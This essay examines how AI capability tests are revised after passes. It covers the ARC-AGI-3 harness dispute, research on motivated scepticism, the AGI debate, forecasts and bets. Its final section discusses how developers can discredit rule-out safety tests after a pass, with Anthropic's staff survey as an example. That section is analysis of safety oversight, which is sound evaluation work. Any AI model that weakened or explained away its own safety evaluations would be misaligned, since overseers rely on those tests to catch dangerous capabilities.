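The third version changed what the test measures. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions as tests of "passive fluid intelligence" and the third as a test of adapting to new interactive environments. In the third version, a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. ARC Prize had previewed these games by August 2025, three months before its competition on the second version closed with a top score of 24%, so the change wasn't a response to a pass on that version.

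The score compares the number of actions a player takes on each level with a human baseline. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the baseline. This was the criterion for a pass from the launch. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public took part in the testing, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it.

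The average person doesn't score 100% on this measure either. A player who takes twice as many actions as the baseline loses marks, but one who takes half as many gains none, and the baseline excludes anyone who gave up. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but we should expect the scoring rule to produce an average well below 100%.

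ARC Prize also said at launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. Lukas Donkers, a game developer on the project, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI, the ARC Prize Foundation Built a Game Studio* that as long as the test remained unsolved, people could be very confident that AGI had not arrived. Both claims are fair if any general intelligence would pass the test and some narrower systems would too. The best model scored 0.51% at launch.

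### The dispute over the harness

In May 2026 ARC Prize published an analysis of 160 games played by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7. According to The Decoder, the analysis attributed both models' scores of below 1% to three systematic reasoning errors. OpenAI then examined some games played by its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and reached a different conclusion. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the model's apparent confusion to the harness.

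ARC Prize's standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action but kept its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began to discard the oldest moves. OpenAI changed both settings by keeping the reasoning and using "compaction", which summarises a long record instead of cutting it off. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

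GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize tested it with both harnesses and published both results. The second harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction.

| Model | Games | Standard harness | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | 7.8% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

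These are the best scores across six levels of reasoning effort. With the adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level. With the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and it did better with no private reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%), possibly because a model without private reasoning has to do its thinking in the visible notes, which the standard harness keeps.

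In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) objects that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The objection is correct, but the headline overstates it. With the same standard harness and the same games, changing only the model raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%. When OpenAI's experiment kept Sol's reasoning too, Sol still scored far below 99%.

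OpenAI was failing the test when it proposed the revision, so the six conditions apply to its proposal as they would to a sceptic's. The defect was specific, and it would have been a defect even if Sol had scored well. Human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the standard harness imposed a handicap that no person faced. OpenAI tested the two settings on the same games but reported only their combined effect. ARC Prize's test of Astra then confirmed that such a harness makes a large difference on private games.

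The adapter seems to keep the construct the same, because it gives a model no information about the games, and the model still has to learn them from scratch. ARC Prize replies that the two harnesses test different things. The standard one gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to cope with it by choosing what to write down. That is reasonable to test, but it means the standard harness measures note-taking skill as well as the ability the games were meant to measure.

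OpenAI did less well on equal scrutiny. It investigated because its own score looked too low, and it reports no experiments on other companies' models. The Decoder described OpenAI's 38.3% as beating the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but OpenAI had used the public games, which were easier for Sol even under the standard harness. OpenAI also didn't say beforehand what it would conclude if the new settings made no difference.

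But ARC Prize had stated the deciding rule before the dispute began. In the spring its president, Gregory Kamradt, told Push to Talk that the foundation would not accept human advice about the games written into the instructions, but would accept anything a company built into its publicly available service, as long as it wasn't aimed at the test. That rule permitted OpenAI's settings. Chollet agreed in July that general-purpose settings open to all customers were fair, provided that companies report the settings and the cost. On the whole, OpenAI's revision was principled, and much of the credit goes to ARC Prize, which had stated a rule, applied it when it favoured OpenAI, and kept both scores.

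The same rule excludes some higher scores from July. Zeng and colleagues built a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and plan with it. With Claude models, it scored 99% on the public games. But the harness includes a lot of human advice on how to approach such games, and ARC Prize hasn't verified the result. The researchers also used a stronger model to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the higher score, which can only raise the total.

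ARC Prize's May analysis looks worse in hindsight because it attributed the failures to the models' reasoning while ARC Prize's own harness was deleting that reasoning after each move. The models' own limits probably caused some of the failures, since Sol still scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average person with the new settings.

### After Astra's pass

Astra's efficiency was more surprising than its score. In the adapter run at maximum effort, which scored 98.6%, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize acknowledges that before the launch it expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines, even in games the machines finished. It now thinks that a leading model either fails to understand a game or plays it about as efficiently as people do.

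Donkers had made a bolder forecast, which he called his personal view. He thought that only a system built on a completely new paradigm would saturate the test, and that no big laboratory would do it by spending money and computing power. A big laboratory's general-purpose model saturated it within six months of the launch. If the test's makers thought this kind of system was nearly certain to fail, then by Bayes' rule the pass should change their minds a lot, either about the systems or about the test.

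ARC Prize wrote that Astra "clears this bar" and called the model a step change in capability. It declined to call Astra AGI because the test's games are small and closed-ended and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world. This refusal isn't goalpost moving, since ARC Prize had said at the test's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

A critic could also object on the grounds of cost or prior knowledge. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted. But cost was never part of the criterion for a pass, so it can't invalidate this one. Prior knowledge is harder to dismiss, because Chollet's formula has included it since 2019, and counting actions measures only the experience a player gets within the game. Astra may have practised on far more games during training than any person plays in a lifetime.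 But people also start with years of experience, and nobody knows how to measure either amount. Until somebody does, this objection could be used to dismiss any pass, so a critic who relies on it should say what measurement would settle it.

The pass also leaves a gap in ARC Prize's argument that AGI hasn't arrived. Kamradt had told Push to Talk that the foundation made a falsifiable claim, that AGI doesn't exist because people can do these problems and AI cannot. AI can now do them with the adapter. The foundation can still use Chollet's standard, under which AGI has arrived once nobody can devise tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. It may well be right to expect that it can devise more such tasks, but until it publishes them, its view that AGI hasn't arrived rests on that expectation rather than on a test result.

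### The 2026 competition and a fourth version

ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. Entrants had to run their systems offline and publish their code. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the second version's private puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, compared with the previous year's 24.03%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes the win as the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Tufa Labs won the competition on the third version with 72.56%, but that version's Grand Prize remains unclaimed.

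With these results, ARC Prize kept a promise it had made two years earlier in the o3 report, to run the competition until an efficient open-source system reached 85%. The 2025 competition kept that threshold but applied it to harder puzzles, before anyone had won on the old ones. ARC Prize had announced the new version in the same passage as the promise, so entrants had some warning.

The results also count against the foundation's January forecast that the remaining gap in efficiency was a matter of "fundamental science and new ideas". *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competing system that scored 87.22% on the second version's public leaderboard in twelve hours on four graphics processors. It used an open language model, compressed to fit the hardware, and many separate improvements to its design and training. Frieder concludes that no single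 component explains the score, which suggests good engineering more than a scientific breakthrough.

The gap between harnesses hasn't closed. According to Faisal, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Which model is best also depends on the harness, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads under the standard one with 81.2%.

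ARC Prize plans to release the fourth version in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap", meaning tasks that require genuinely new ideas. This could be a bigger change than the third version was, because until now every puzzle had to be easy for ordinary people, and most people rarely have such ideas. If the average person fails the new test too, a machine's failure will be weak evidence that it falls short of human intelligence.

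ARC Prize also needs to say what counts as invention. It cites the recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by Levent Alpöge working with Claude, as an example of AI working exhaustively through a problem that people had already formalised, but some mathematicians might call that invention. ARC Prize could settle the question before anyone takes the test by publishing examples of answers that would and wouldn't qualify.

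### The series against the six conditions

| Condition | Case for the series | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Stated defect | ARC Prize warned about brute force before o3's result | It reported the new overfitting only after scores had risen |
| Shown effect | It published the costs that made o3's pass inefficient | It couldn't say how much overfitting had raised scores |
| Same construct | It announced that the third version measures something new | One name, with "AGI" in it, covers different abilities |
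| Equal scrutiny | It tests people as well as models | People's "100%" describes a group, and the standard harness erased only the models' reasoning |
| Advance commitment | It published the third version's pass criterion and what a pass would not prove | It has never named a result that would show AGI |
| Record kept | It keeps separate leaderboards and admitted a failed forecast | It promised adapter scores only from September 2026, so earlier models may keep scores that are too low |

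The first two conditions matter less here than they would for most revisions, because ARC Prize still counts the old passes and never claimed that o3 or Astra had failed. The series also does fairly well by Lakatos's standard, although several of its recent predictions failed.

ARC Prize's record on equal scrutiny is mixed. It has done more human testing than most test makers, but it tends to publicise the figure that makes people look better. Stating the average person's score beside every "100%" would fix this with little effort.

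The ARC series is weakest on advance commitment. ARC Prize says clearly what a pass on any single version would and wouldn't mean, but for the whole series it offers only Chollet's standard, and nobody can observe that a task is impossible to devise. Designers who look for tasks that machines fail will probably find some for a long time, just as they could find tasks that people fail. In this respect ARC Prize resembles the imaginary critic who publishes a new test every year, although it concedes far more after each pass than she does.

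ARC Prize could make the standard checkable by using how long each version lasts. The first lasted five years before o3's score, the second about a year, and the third less than six months. ARC Prize could commit in advance, for example, to accepting that the gap between ordinary people and AI on such tasks has closed if three new versions in a row are each passed within a month of release.

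## Evidence about the people who revise

Unlike ARC Prize, most people who reinterpret a test leave no record of what they expected, so readers have to guess at their motives. Readers usually suspect motivated scepticism, which means checking unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence. Psychologists have shown that people do this, but their experiments let us infer less than one might expect about any particular critic.

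### Judging unwelcome studies

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the best-known experiment. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford students and chose 48 with strong, consistent views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared neighbouring states and the other followed murder rates over time, and the researchers varied which method went with which finding.

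The students rated each study on a scale from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020), who later repeated the experiment, give the original averages.

| | Study that found deterrence | Study that found none |
|---|---|---|
| How well done, according to supporters | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| How well done, according to opponents | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| How convincing, according to supporters | 1.4 | −1.8 |
| How convincing, according to opponents | −2.1 | 0.1 |

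The students also reported that reading both studies had strengthened their views, by 1.5 points for supporters and 1.7 for opponents. But when they had seen only a study's result, both sides moved towards it. After seeing a result that showed deterrence, supporters moved 1.3 points towards the death penalty and opponents moved 0.4 points. The two sides moved apart only after they had read how the studies were done and what was wrong with them. Nearly every AI test has real faults, so a reader who wants to resist a result can usually find a reason.

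Guess and Coppock got very similar ratings from 118 people online. They dispute the conclusion that mixed evidence polarizes people, because every student in the original experiment saw both studies and there was no control group. When they randomly varied how much evidence people saw for each side, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that some people become more extreme after seeing mixed evidence, but not often. So there is good evidence that people rate unwelcome studies lower, but much weaker evidence that this stops the findings from changing their views.

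Marking them down can even be reasonable. Suppose a woman is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder. She thinks a new study has an 80% chance of being sound, in which case it gets the right answer 90% of the time. Otherwise it is no better than a coin toss. If the study finds deterrence, she should become 87% confident that it was sound. If it finds none, she should become only 59% confident, although the method is the same. But she should also change her mind about the death penalty. A finding of no deterrence has an 18% chance of appearing if deterrence is real and an 82% chance if it isn't, so her confidence in deterrence should fall to

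(0.90 × 0.18) / (0.90 × 0.18 + 0.10 × 0.82) ≈ 66%.

An AI researcher with good grounds for thinking that a system can't reason may reasonably doubt the test when the system passes it. That doubt becomes unreasonable if the result doesn't change the researcher's view of the system at all.

*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker. Peter Ditto and David Lopez's 1992 experiments, which Decision Science News summarises in *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, examined when people stop checking. The researchers told people that a test strip would react to their saliva and reveal a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Some people thought a colour change meant they had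 the deficiency, and others thought it meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People who took this as bad news waited longer before accepting the result.

In another of their experiments, people judged a student by turning over cards with information about him. According to Decision Science News, people who liked him kept turning over cards, hoping to find something nice to say, while people who disliked him stopped after a few. In the same way, a sceptic may keep checking a test after a pass and end up doubting it too much, while an enthusiast may stop as soon as the score looks good and doubt it too little.

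### When a biased critic is right

All these experiments compare groups of people. To detect the same bias in one critic, we would need to know what she would have said if the system had failed, and we usually can't find out. A conference could test its reviewers for this bias by sending half of them a paper in which a model passes a new test, and the other half the same paper with a failing score. If the first group found many more faults in the test, that would be evidence of motivated scepticism among the reviewers, although it wouldn't show which of them were biased.

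Proving that a critic is biased would not show that her objection is wrong. Someone who hates the idea of a thinking machine may search for weeks until she finds that the test's answers leaked, and her motive doesn't change the fact that they did. MacCoun (1998) describes the sociologist Robert Merton's norms of science, which include judging a claim by impersonal criteria, regardless of who made it. Motivated critics can be very useful because they look for faults that nobody else has a reason to look for.

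A critic's bias is better evidence of what she has left out than of whether the faults she reports are real. If she wanted the system to fail, she has probably looked less hard for correct answers that the grader rejected. We should accept the faults she proves and ask someone with the opposite motive to check the same test.

It is also unclear how far the laboratory results apply to experts. Lord and colleagues gave their students the criticisms of each study, while an expert has to find her own. Expertise could make her better at recognising a sound test, or better at finding reasons to reject one she dislikes.

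### The AI effect

AI researchers have complained about motivated scepticism for decades. They use the term "AI effect" for the tendency to stop treating a task as evidence of intelligence once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, described it in *Machines Who Think*. A well-known joke, "Tesler's theorem", defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet.

Chess is the usual example. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and critics said it had won by brute force without understanding. They had changed their view of chess after the test was passed, but they had a good independent reason. Anyone could check that Deep Blue could do nothing except play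 chess, which showed that people had been wrong about what chess requires.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2002 that people call a system "just computation" once they understand it. This is a worse reason to revise a test. Every program is computation, including the ones that fail, so the label doesn't distinguish programs that have an ability from those that lack it.

The history of the AI effect is also weaker evidence against critics than it looks. Much of it consists of remarks by people who work on AI or write about it sympathetically, and nobody has counted how often critics kept their word. Some examples involve only a change of label. People rarely call text-recognition software AI any more, but they don't deny that it can read printed text. Different people may also have said in the 1970s that chess required intelligence and in 1997 that it didn't. To show that someone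 moved the goalposts, we need statements by the same person about the same test from before and after it was passed.

### The Turing test and the date of an objection

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that questioners took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular kind of person. Without those instructions it fooled questioners 36% of the time, so they were right 64% of the time, which is still below Turing's 70%.

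Philosophers had objected to the test decades earlier. In 1980 John Searle argued that someone following a rulebook for Chinese characters could hold a conversation in Chinese without understanding a word of it. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation and looks up the right one.

The 2025 pass can't have caused objections that people published in 1980 and 1981. Someone who has accepted Searle's argument since then can dismiss the pass without moving the goalposts, as Hofstadter could with the Winograd schemas. The date of an objection is therefore a simple and useful check on motive, but so many objections to AI are on record that a critic can usually find an old one after any pass. We should ask whether the critic accepted the objection before the pass, and whether she also ignored machines' failures on the test.

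The date of an objection also doesn't affect whether it is correct. Some good objections have to come late, since nobody can show that a system benefited from leaked answers until it has taken the test. And some old objections are weaker than they seem. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin repeats the objection that an unintelligent look-up table could pass. He is right that a pass doesn't guarantee intelligence, but the example barely weakens a pass as evidence, because nobody could build the table. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10³⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin replies that language models prove an unintelligent system can give good answers without being that large. But this assumes the models are unintelligent, which the test was supposed to help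 us find out.

### Unequal standards for people and machines

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone separates what a system can do in principle from what it does on a particular test. For example, image classifiers can change their answers after someone alters a picture too slightly for a person to notice. This may not show that the classifiers fail to see objects, because people may be safe from such changes only because their eyes are too coarse to detect them. Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people the machines' limits, or designing a suitable version of the task for each.

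Millière and Rathkopf divide anthropocentric bias into two types. The first is treating every failure by a machine as a lack of ability, even when something incidental caused it. The second is discounting a machine's success because it reached the answer differently from a person. The second type is harder to assess, because a different method is sometimes a shortcut that will fail on other problems. A critic who suspects this can predict where the method will fail and test that prediction, as McCoy and colleagues did with word overlap.

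In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Samuel Bowman argues that researchers who want to resist hype often exaggerate AI's limits, for instance by citing an old system's failures as if current systems shared them. He calls this underclaiming. In 2017 Jia and Liang showed that adding an irrelevant sentence to a passage could mislead systems that answered questions about it, and later papers kept citing this result after much better systems had appeared. Bowman warns that researchers who underclaim will lose credibility, and that people will be less prepared for the harm that capable systems can do.

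### The *Nature* comment and its critics

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a comment in *Nature* that AI already has human-level general intelligence. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing test.) They think people apply a double standard. We infer other people's intelligence from their conversation and problem-solving without looking inside their heads, and they argue that we should do the same for machines. According to Johnson, they describe three levels of evidence: ordinary conversation, expert work such as gold-medal performance at olympiads, and revolutionary scientific discovery. They judge that leading models have reached the second level, and note that few people reach the third.

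Maudlin defends the double standard by pointing out that we normally recognise fruit in a shop at a glance, but would look more carefully if we knew that many people were making convincing fakes. Machines have ways of passing tests that people mostly lack, such as having read millions of exam answers. This is a good reason to check a machine's pass more carefully, but not to reject one that survives the checks. When another reader asked whether good enough results could ever persuade him, Maudlin said that output alone never could.

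Vannacci (2026) objects in *AI and the human mind* that people and language models are not equally mysterious. He argues that we know models work by predicting text, so we can explain what they do without supposing that they understand anything. He would accept that a machine had general intelligence only if its known mechanism couldn't fully account for its behaviour. It is hard to see how any machine could meet this standard, because engineers know the basic mechanism of every machine they build, and that mechanism, described in enough detail, accounts for everything the machine does. People might fail it too if neuroscientists ever explained the brain.

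Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the other side changed the standard. They cite Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and complain that people have since weakened it to high scores on benchmarks. Their standard is much older than the passes they dismiss, so it satisfies the check on dates. However, the definition as they present it sets no minimum for the range of environments, so we can't use it alone to decide whether a system has passed.

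Some of Quattrociocchi and colleagues' evidence is weak. They cite an estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but that gain also depends on how quickly businesses adopt AI. They play down AI's solutions to open mathematics problems because the models had mostly searched and recombined existing techniques, and because some of the problems were obscure. The point about obscurity no longer holds, since Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. The point about recombination is harder to dismiss. An OpenAI model had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis in October, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the paper on that proof presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But human mathematicians also combine existing methods, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues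 don't say how much originality they would require of a person.

Chen and colleagues may have shifted their own standard too. The philosopher Daniel Story points out on Daily Nous that they start by defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. When critics mention tasks that involve moving a body, Chen and colleagues call the demand anthropocentric, although their own definition refers to humans. They could avoid the problem by saying at the start that they exclude physical tasks.

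*Turing cycles* (2026) suggests that whether AI has reached human-level intelligence is a flawed question, because such intelligence consists of many related abilities and the answer can be yes in one sense and no in another. *Summits and Goalposts* quotes a similar point by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, who thinks "AGI" was a more useful word when all systems were far from it. Today's systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. Two people can therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, without either having moved the goalposts.

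### The interest in a generous reading

Enthusiasts have been wrong about AI for as long as sceptics have. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists failed forecasts by some of the field's founders. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years; it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The site lists only predictions that have failed or are still open, so we can't use it to estimate how often optimists are wrong, but it does show that these researchers expected too much despite their expertise.

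Developers also have money at stake. Quattrociocchi and colleagues note that weaker definitions of AGI spread while commercial incentives to claim it were growing. Chen and colleagues think commercial pressure can also raise the standard, because business leaders want perfect reliability and other qualities we don't demand of an intelligent person. Both could be true, since a company selling a model gains if it is easier to call the model intelligent, but a customer deciding whether to replace staff needs it to be highly reliable.

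A developer can exaggerate without reporting anything false. Suppose a model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the developer runs the test five times and publishes only the best score, it will overstate the model's average by about 3.5 points. Engineers may do this unintentionally, by rerunning a test after a disappointing score and stopping after a pleasing one, like the people who got good news from the test strip. Publishing every run would solve the problem.

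OpenAI's release of mathematical results in October 2026 shows how a true number can mislead. The company published papers on 372 open problems, including 90 from a list of the 500 most important. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the papers covered about 9% of them. An earlier announcement had given a success rate of 45%. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, which is 6% of those it tried. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results.

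These results are still extraordinary. A company's interest in announcing results doesn't make them false, any more than a critic's dislike of AI makes her objection false. OpenAI supplied complete, computer-checkable proofs for 42% of the results, and those are correct regardless of who published them. The low success rate matters for estimating how likely the model is to solve the next problem, but a handful of correct proofs is enough to show that AI can solve important open problems.

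Some of the objections that followed had little to do with what the model could do. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson answers people who complained that the results had no practical use. He says he knows of no direct applications, but that anyone who harps on this misunderstands how mathematics progresses. He also describes a statement in which the Association for Human Mathematics protested that mathematicians hadn't asked for the work. Solving an open problem never required a useful result or anyone's permission, so neither complaint is a reason to withdraw credit. Mathematicians may still have good reasons to be upset about how OpenAI behaved.

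### Does AI mainly find counterexamples?

Some people also played down the mathematics by saying that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A counterexample is a single case that refutes a general claim, and looking for one might suit a machine that can try many possibilities quickly. The idea had some support in August 2026, when the mathematician Timothy Gowers examined it in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* He noted that AI could also prove difficult statements, but that nearly all the most famous problems it had solved, including the Jacobian conjecture, were solved with counterexamples.

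He also explained why people should define a counterexample before they count any. Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large whole number (now usually stated for odd numbers) is the sum of three primes. This refutes the claim that for every number N, some larger number is not such a sum. The claim fails for the N that Vinogradov found, so one could call N a counterexample, but nobody would, because the hard part was proving something about all the numbers above N. Without an agreed definition, a critic could reclassify inconvenient proofs as counterexamples after seeing them.

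Later counts did not support the idea. Leech and colleagues found that only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples. The share among human results may be even lower, so that figure needs a human comparison. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) provides one, using a ranking of open problems by how often papers mention them. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the previous decade. It also found that 32 of the top 100 problems had been resolved in six months, when the previous record for a whole year was four.

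The comparison is imperfect because people and AI solved different problems, and counterexamples may be easier to find for some problems than others. But if AI were mainly good at counterexamples, we would expect them to make up a much larger share of its solutions than of people's. Someone who found this idea plausible in August had a reason, and giving it up in December would show that they were following the evidence.

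### Forecasts, bets and their wording

A forecast records how difficult someone thought a task was before a machine did it. If a researcher gave a system a 5% chance of passing a test, she can't easily claim afterwards that the test was trivial. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared many forecasts with what had happened in the 18 months before October 2026. The table combines some of his examples with two of the old failures. Superforecasters are people with excellent records of predicting world events, and METR is a research group that measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can do would take a person.

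| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| World chess champion by 1968 | Simon and Newell, 1958 | 1997 |
| Average human intelligence by 1978 | Minsky, 1970 | Not by 1978 |
| An unsolved problem like the Millennium problems by about 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, 2024 | 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
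| 80% success on three-hour tasks by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | April 2026 |
| $90 billion in yearly revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. He describes the leaders of AI companies as only slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. That description is generous, because 18 months is three times as long as they predicted. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

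He also gives an example of an overconfident sceptic. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would make this kind of progress in mathematics, Gary Marcus, one of the critics who replied to the *Nature* comment, called the forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus's mistake is a reason to trust his forecasts about mathematics less, but it doesn't refute his other arguments.

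People who bet lose something if they are wrong, so both sides have a reason to want to be accurate. Kunda (1990) concluded from earlier research that people who want to be accurate think harder and attend to the relevant information more carefully. Betting also forces people who disagree to write down terms that both accept.

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor that image models would be able to draw complicated scenes by June 2025. They agreed on five descriptions, such as a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth. Alexander would win if, for three of the five, a model got every detail right in at least one of ten attempts. They named a judge in case they disagreed.

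Three months later, Alexander announced that he had won with pictures from Google's Imagen. Google didn't let the model draw people, so the pictures had robots instead, and many readers thought other details were wrong too. Vitor objected, and Alexander withdrew his claim. He claimed victory again in 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-4o drew the original scenes.

The written terms helped because everyone could see that a robot in a library didn't match a description of a woman in a library. But the terms didn't say what to do if a company's rules blocked part of a description, and Alexander announced the result before Vitor or a judge had agreed to it. Even a clear win would show only that the model can draw the scenes. Vitor could have paid and still doubted that the model understood them, unless the bet had also said what the loser would concede.

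A change to the test can also make a forecast hard to judge. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, but that score almost certainly comes from the version Epoch AI corrected in June, and the corrections had raised models' scores. Todd's forecast for 2026 was too low in any case, because GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 52% on the old version. We can't tell how much of the remaining gap is due to faster progress and how much to the corrections. A forecaster can avoid this problem by naming the version of the test and saying what will happen to the forecast if the test changes.

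## When passing a test triggers safety obligations

Developers usually want their models to pass capability tests, but they may not want a pass that triggers safety obligations. If a test shows that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, its developer may have to add safeguards, delay the release or submit to outside review. The developer then benefits from a decision that the test was invalid, and often makes that decision itself.

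### Rule-out tests

Many safety tests are rule-out tests. The tester chooses tasks that any model with the dangerous ability should be able to do, and takes failure as proof that the ability is absent. If a model passes, the tester can no longer use the test to rule out the ability, but the pass doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. A model could answer every exam question about laboratory methods and still be little help to someone doing an experiment.

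Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability would pass the test 98% of the time, and a model without it 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a failure lowers the 10% chance to about 0.6%, while a pass raises it only to about 15%.

Now suppose the model passes, and the developer then shows that the test was worthless because the answers had leaked. The probability goes back to 10%. It would fall to 0.6% only if the model failed a sound test. Even 10% may be too high to drop the safeguards. If missing a real danger is 50 times as bad as keeping needless safeguards, the developer should keep them whenever the probability is above about 2%. A developer that discredits a rule-out test after a pass therefore needs other evidence that its model is safe.

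### From automated tests to a staff survey

Anthropic has published more of its revisions than most developers. Its voluntary safety policy, first issued in 2023, describes capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company stopped relying on prespecified tests in October 2024 and would instead make a case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. Anthropic explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. Those are good reasons, but Anthropic also gave up the simplest kind of advance commitment.

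One threshold concerned models that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Models had saturated most of the automated tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the evaluation group METR examined the survey. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 respondents had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen "Unlikely", and the result would have looked like a unanimous no.

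Anthropic contacted the five people who initially gave a higher answer, and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five. But Anthropic checked only the answers that implied more risk, so it would not have contacted someone who had misread the question and chosen the lowest answer.

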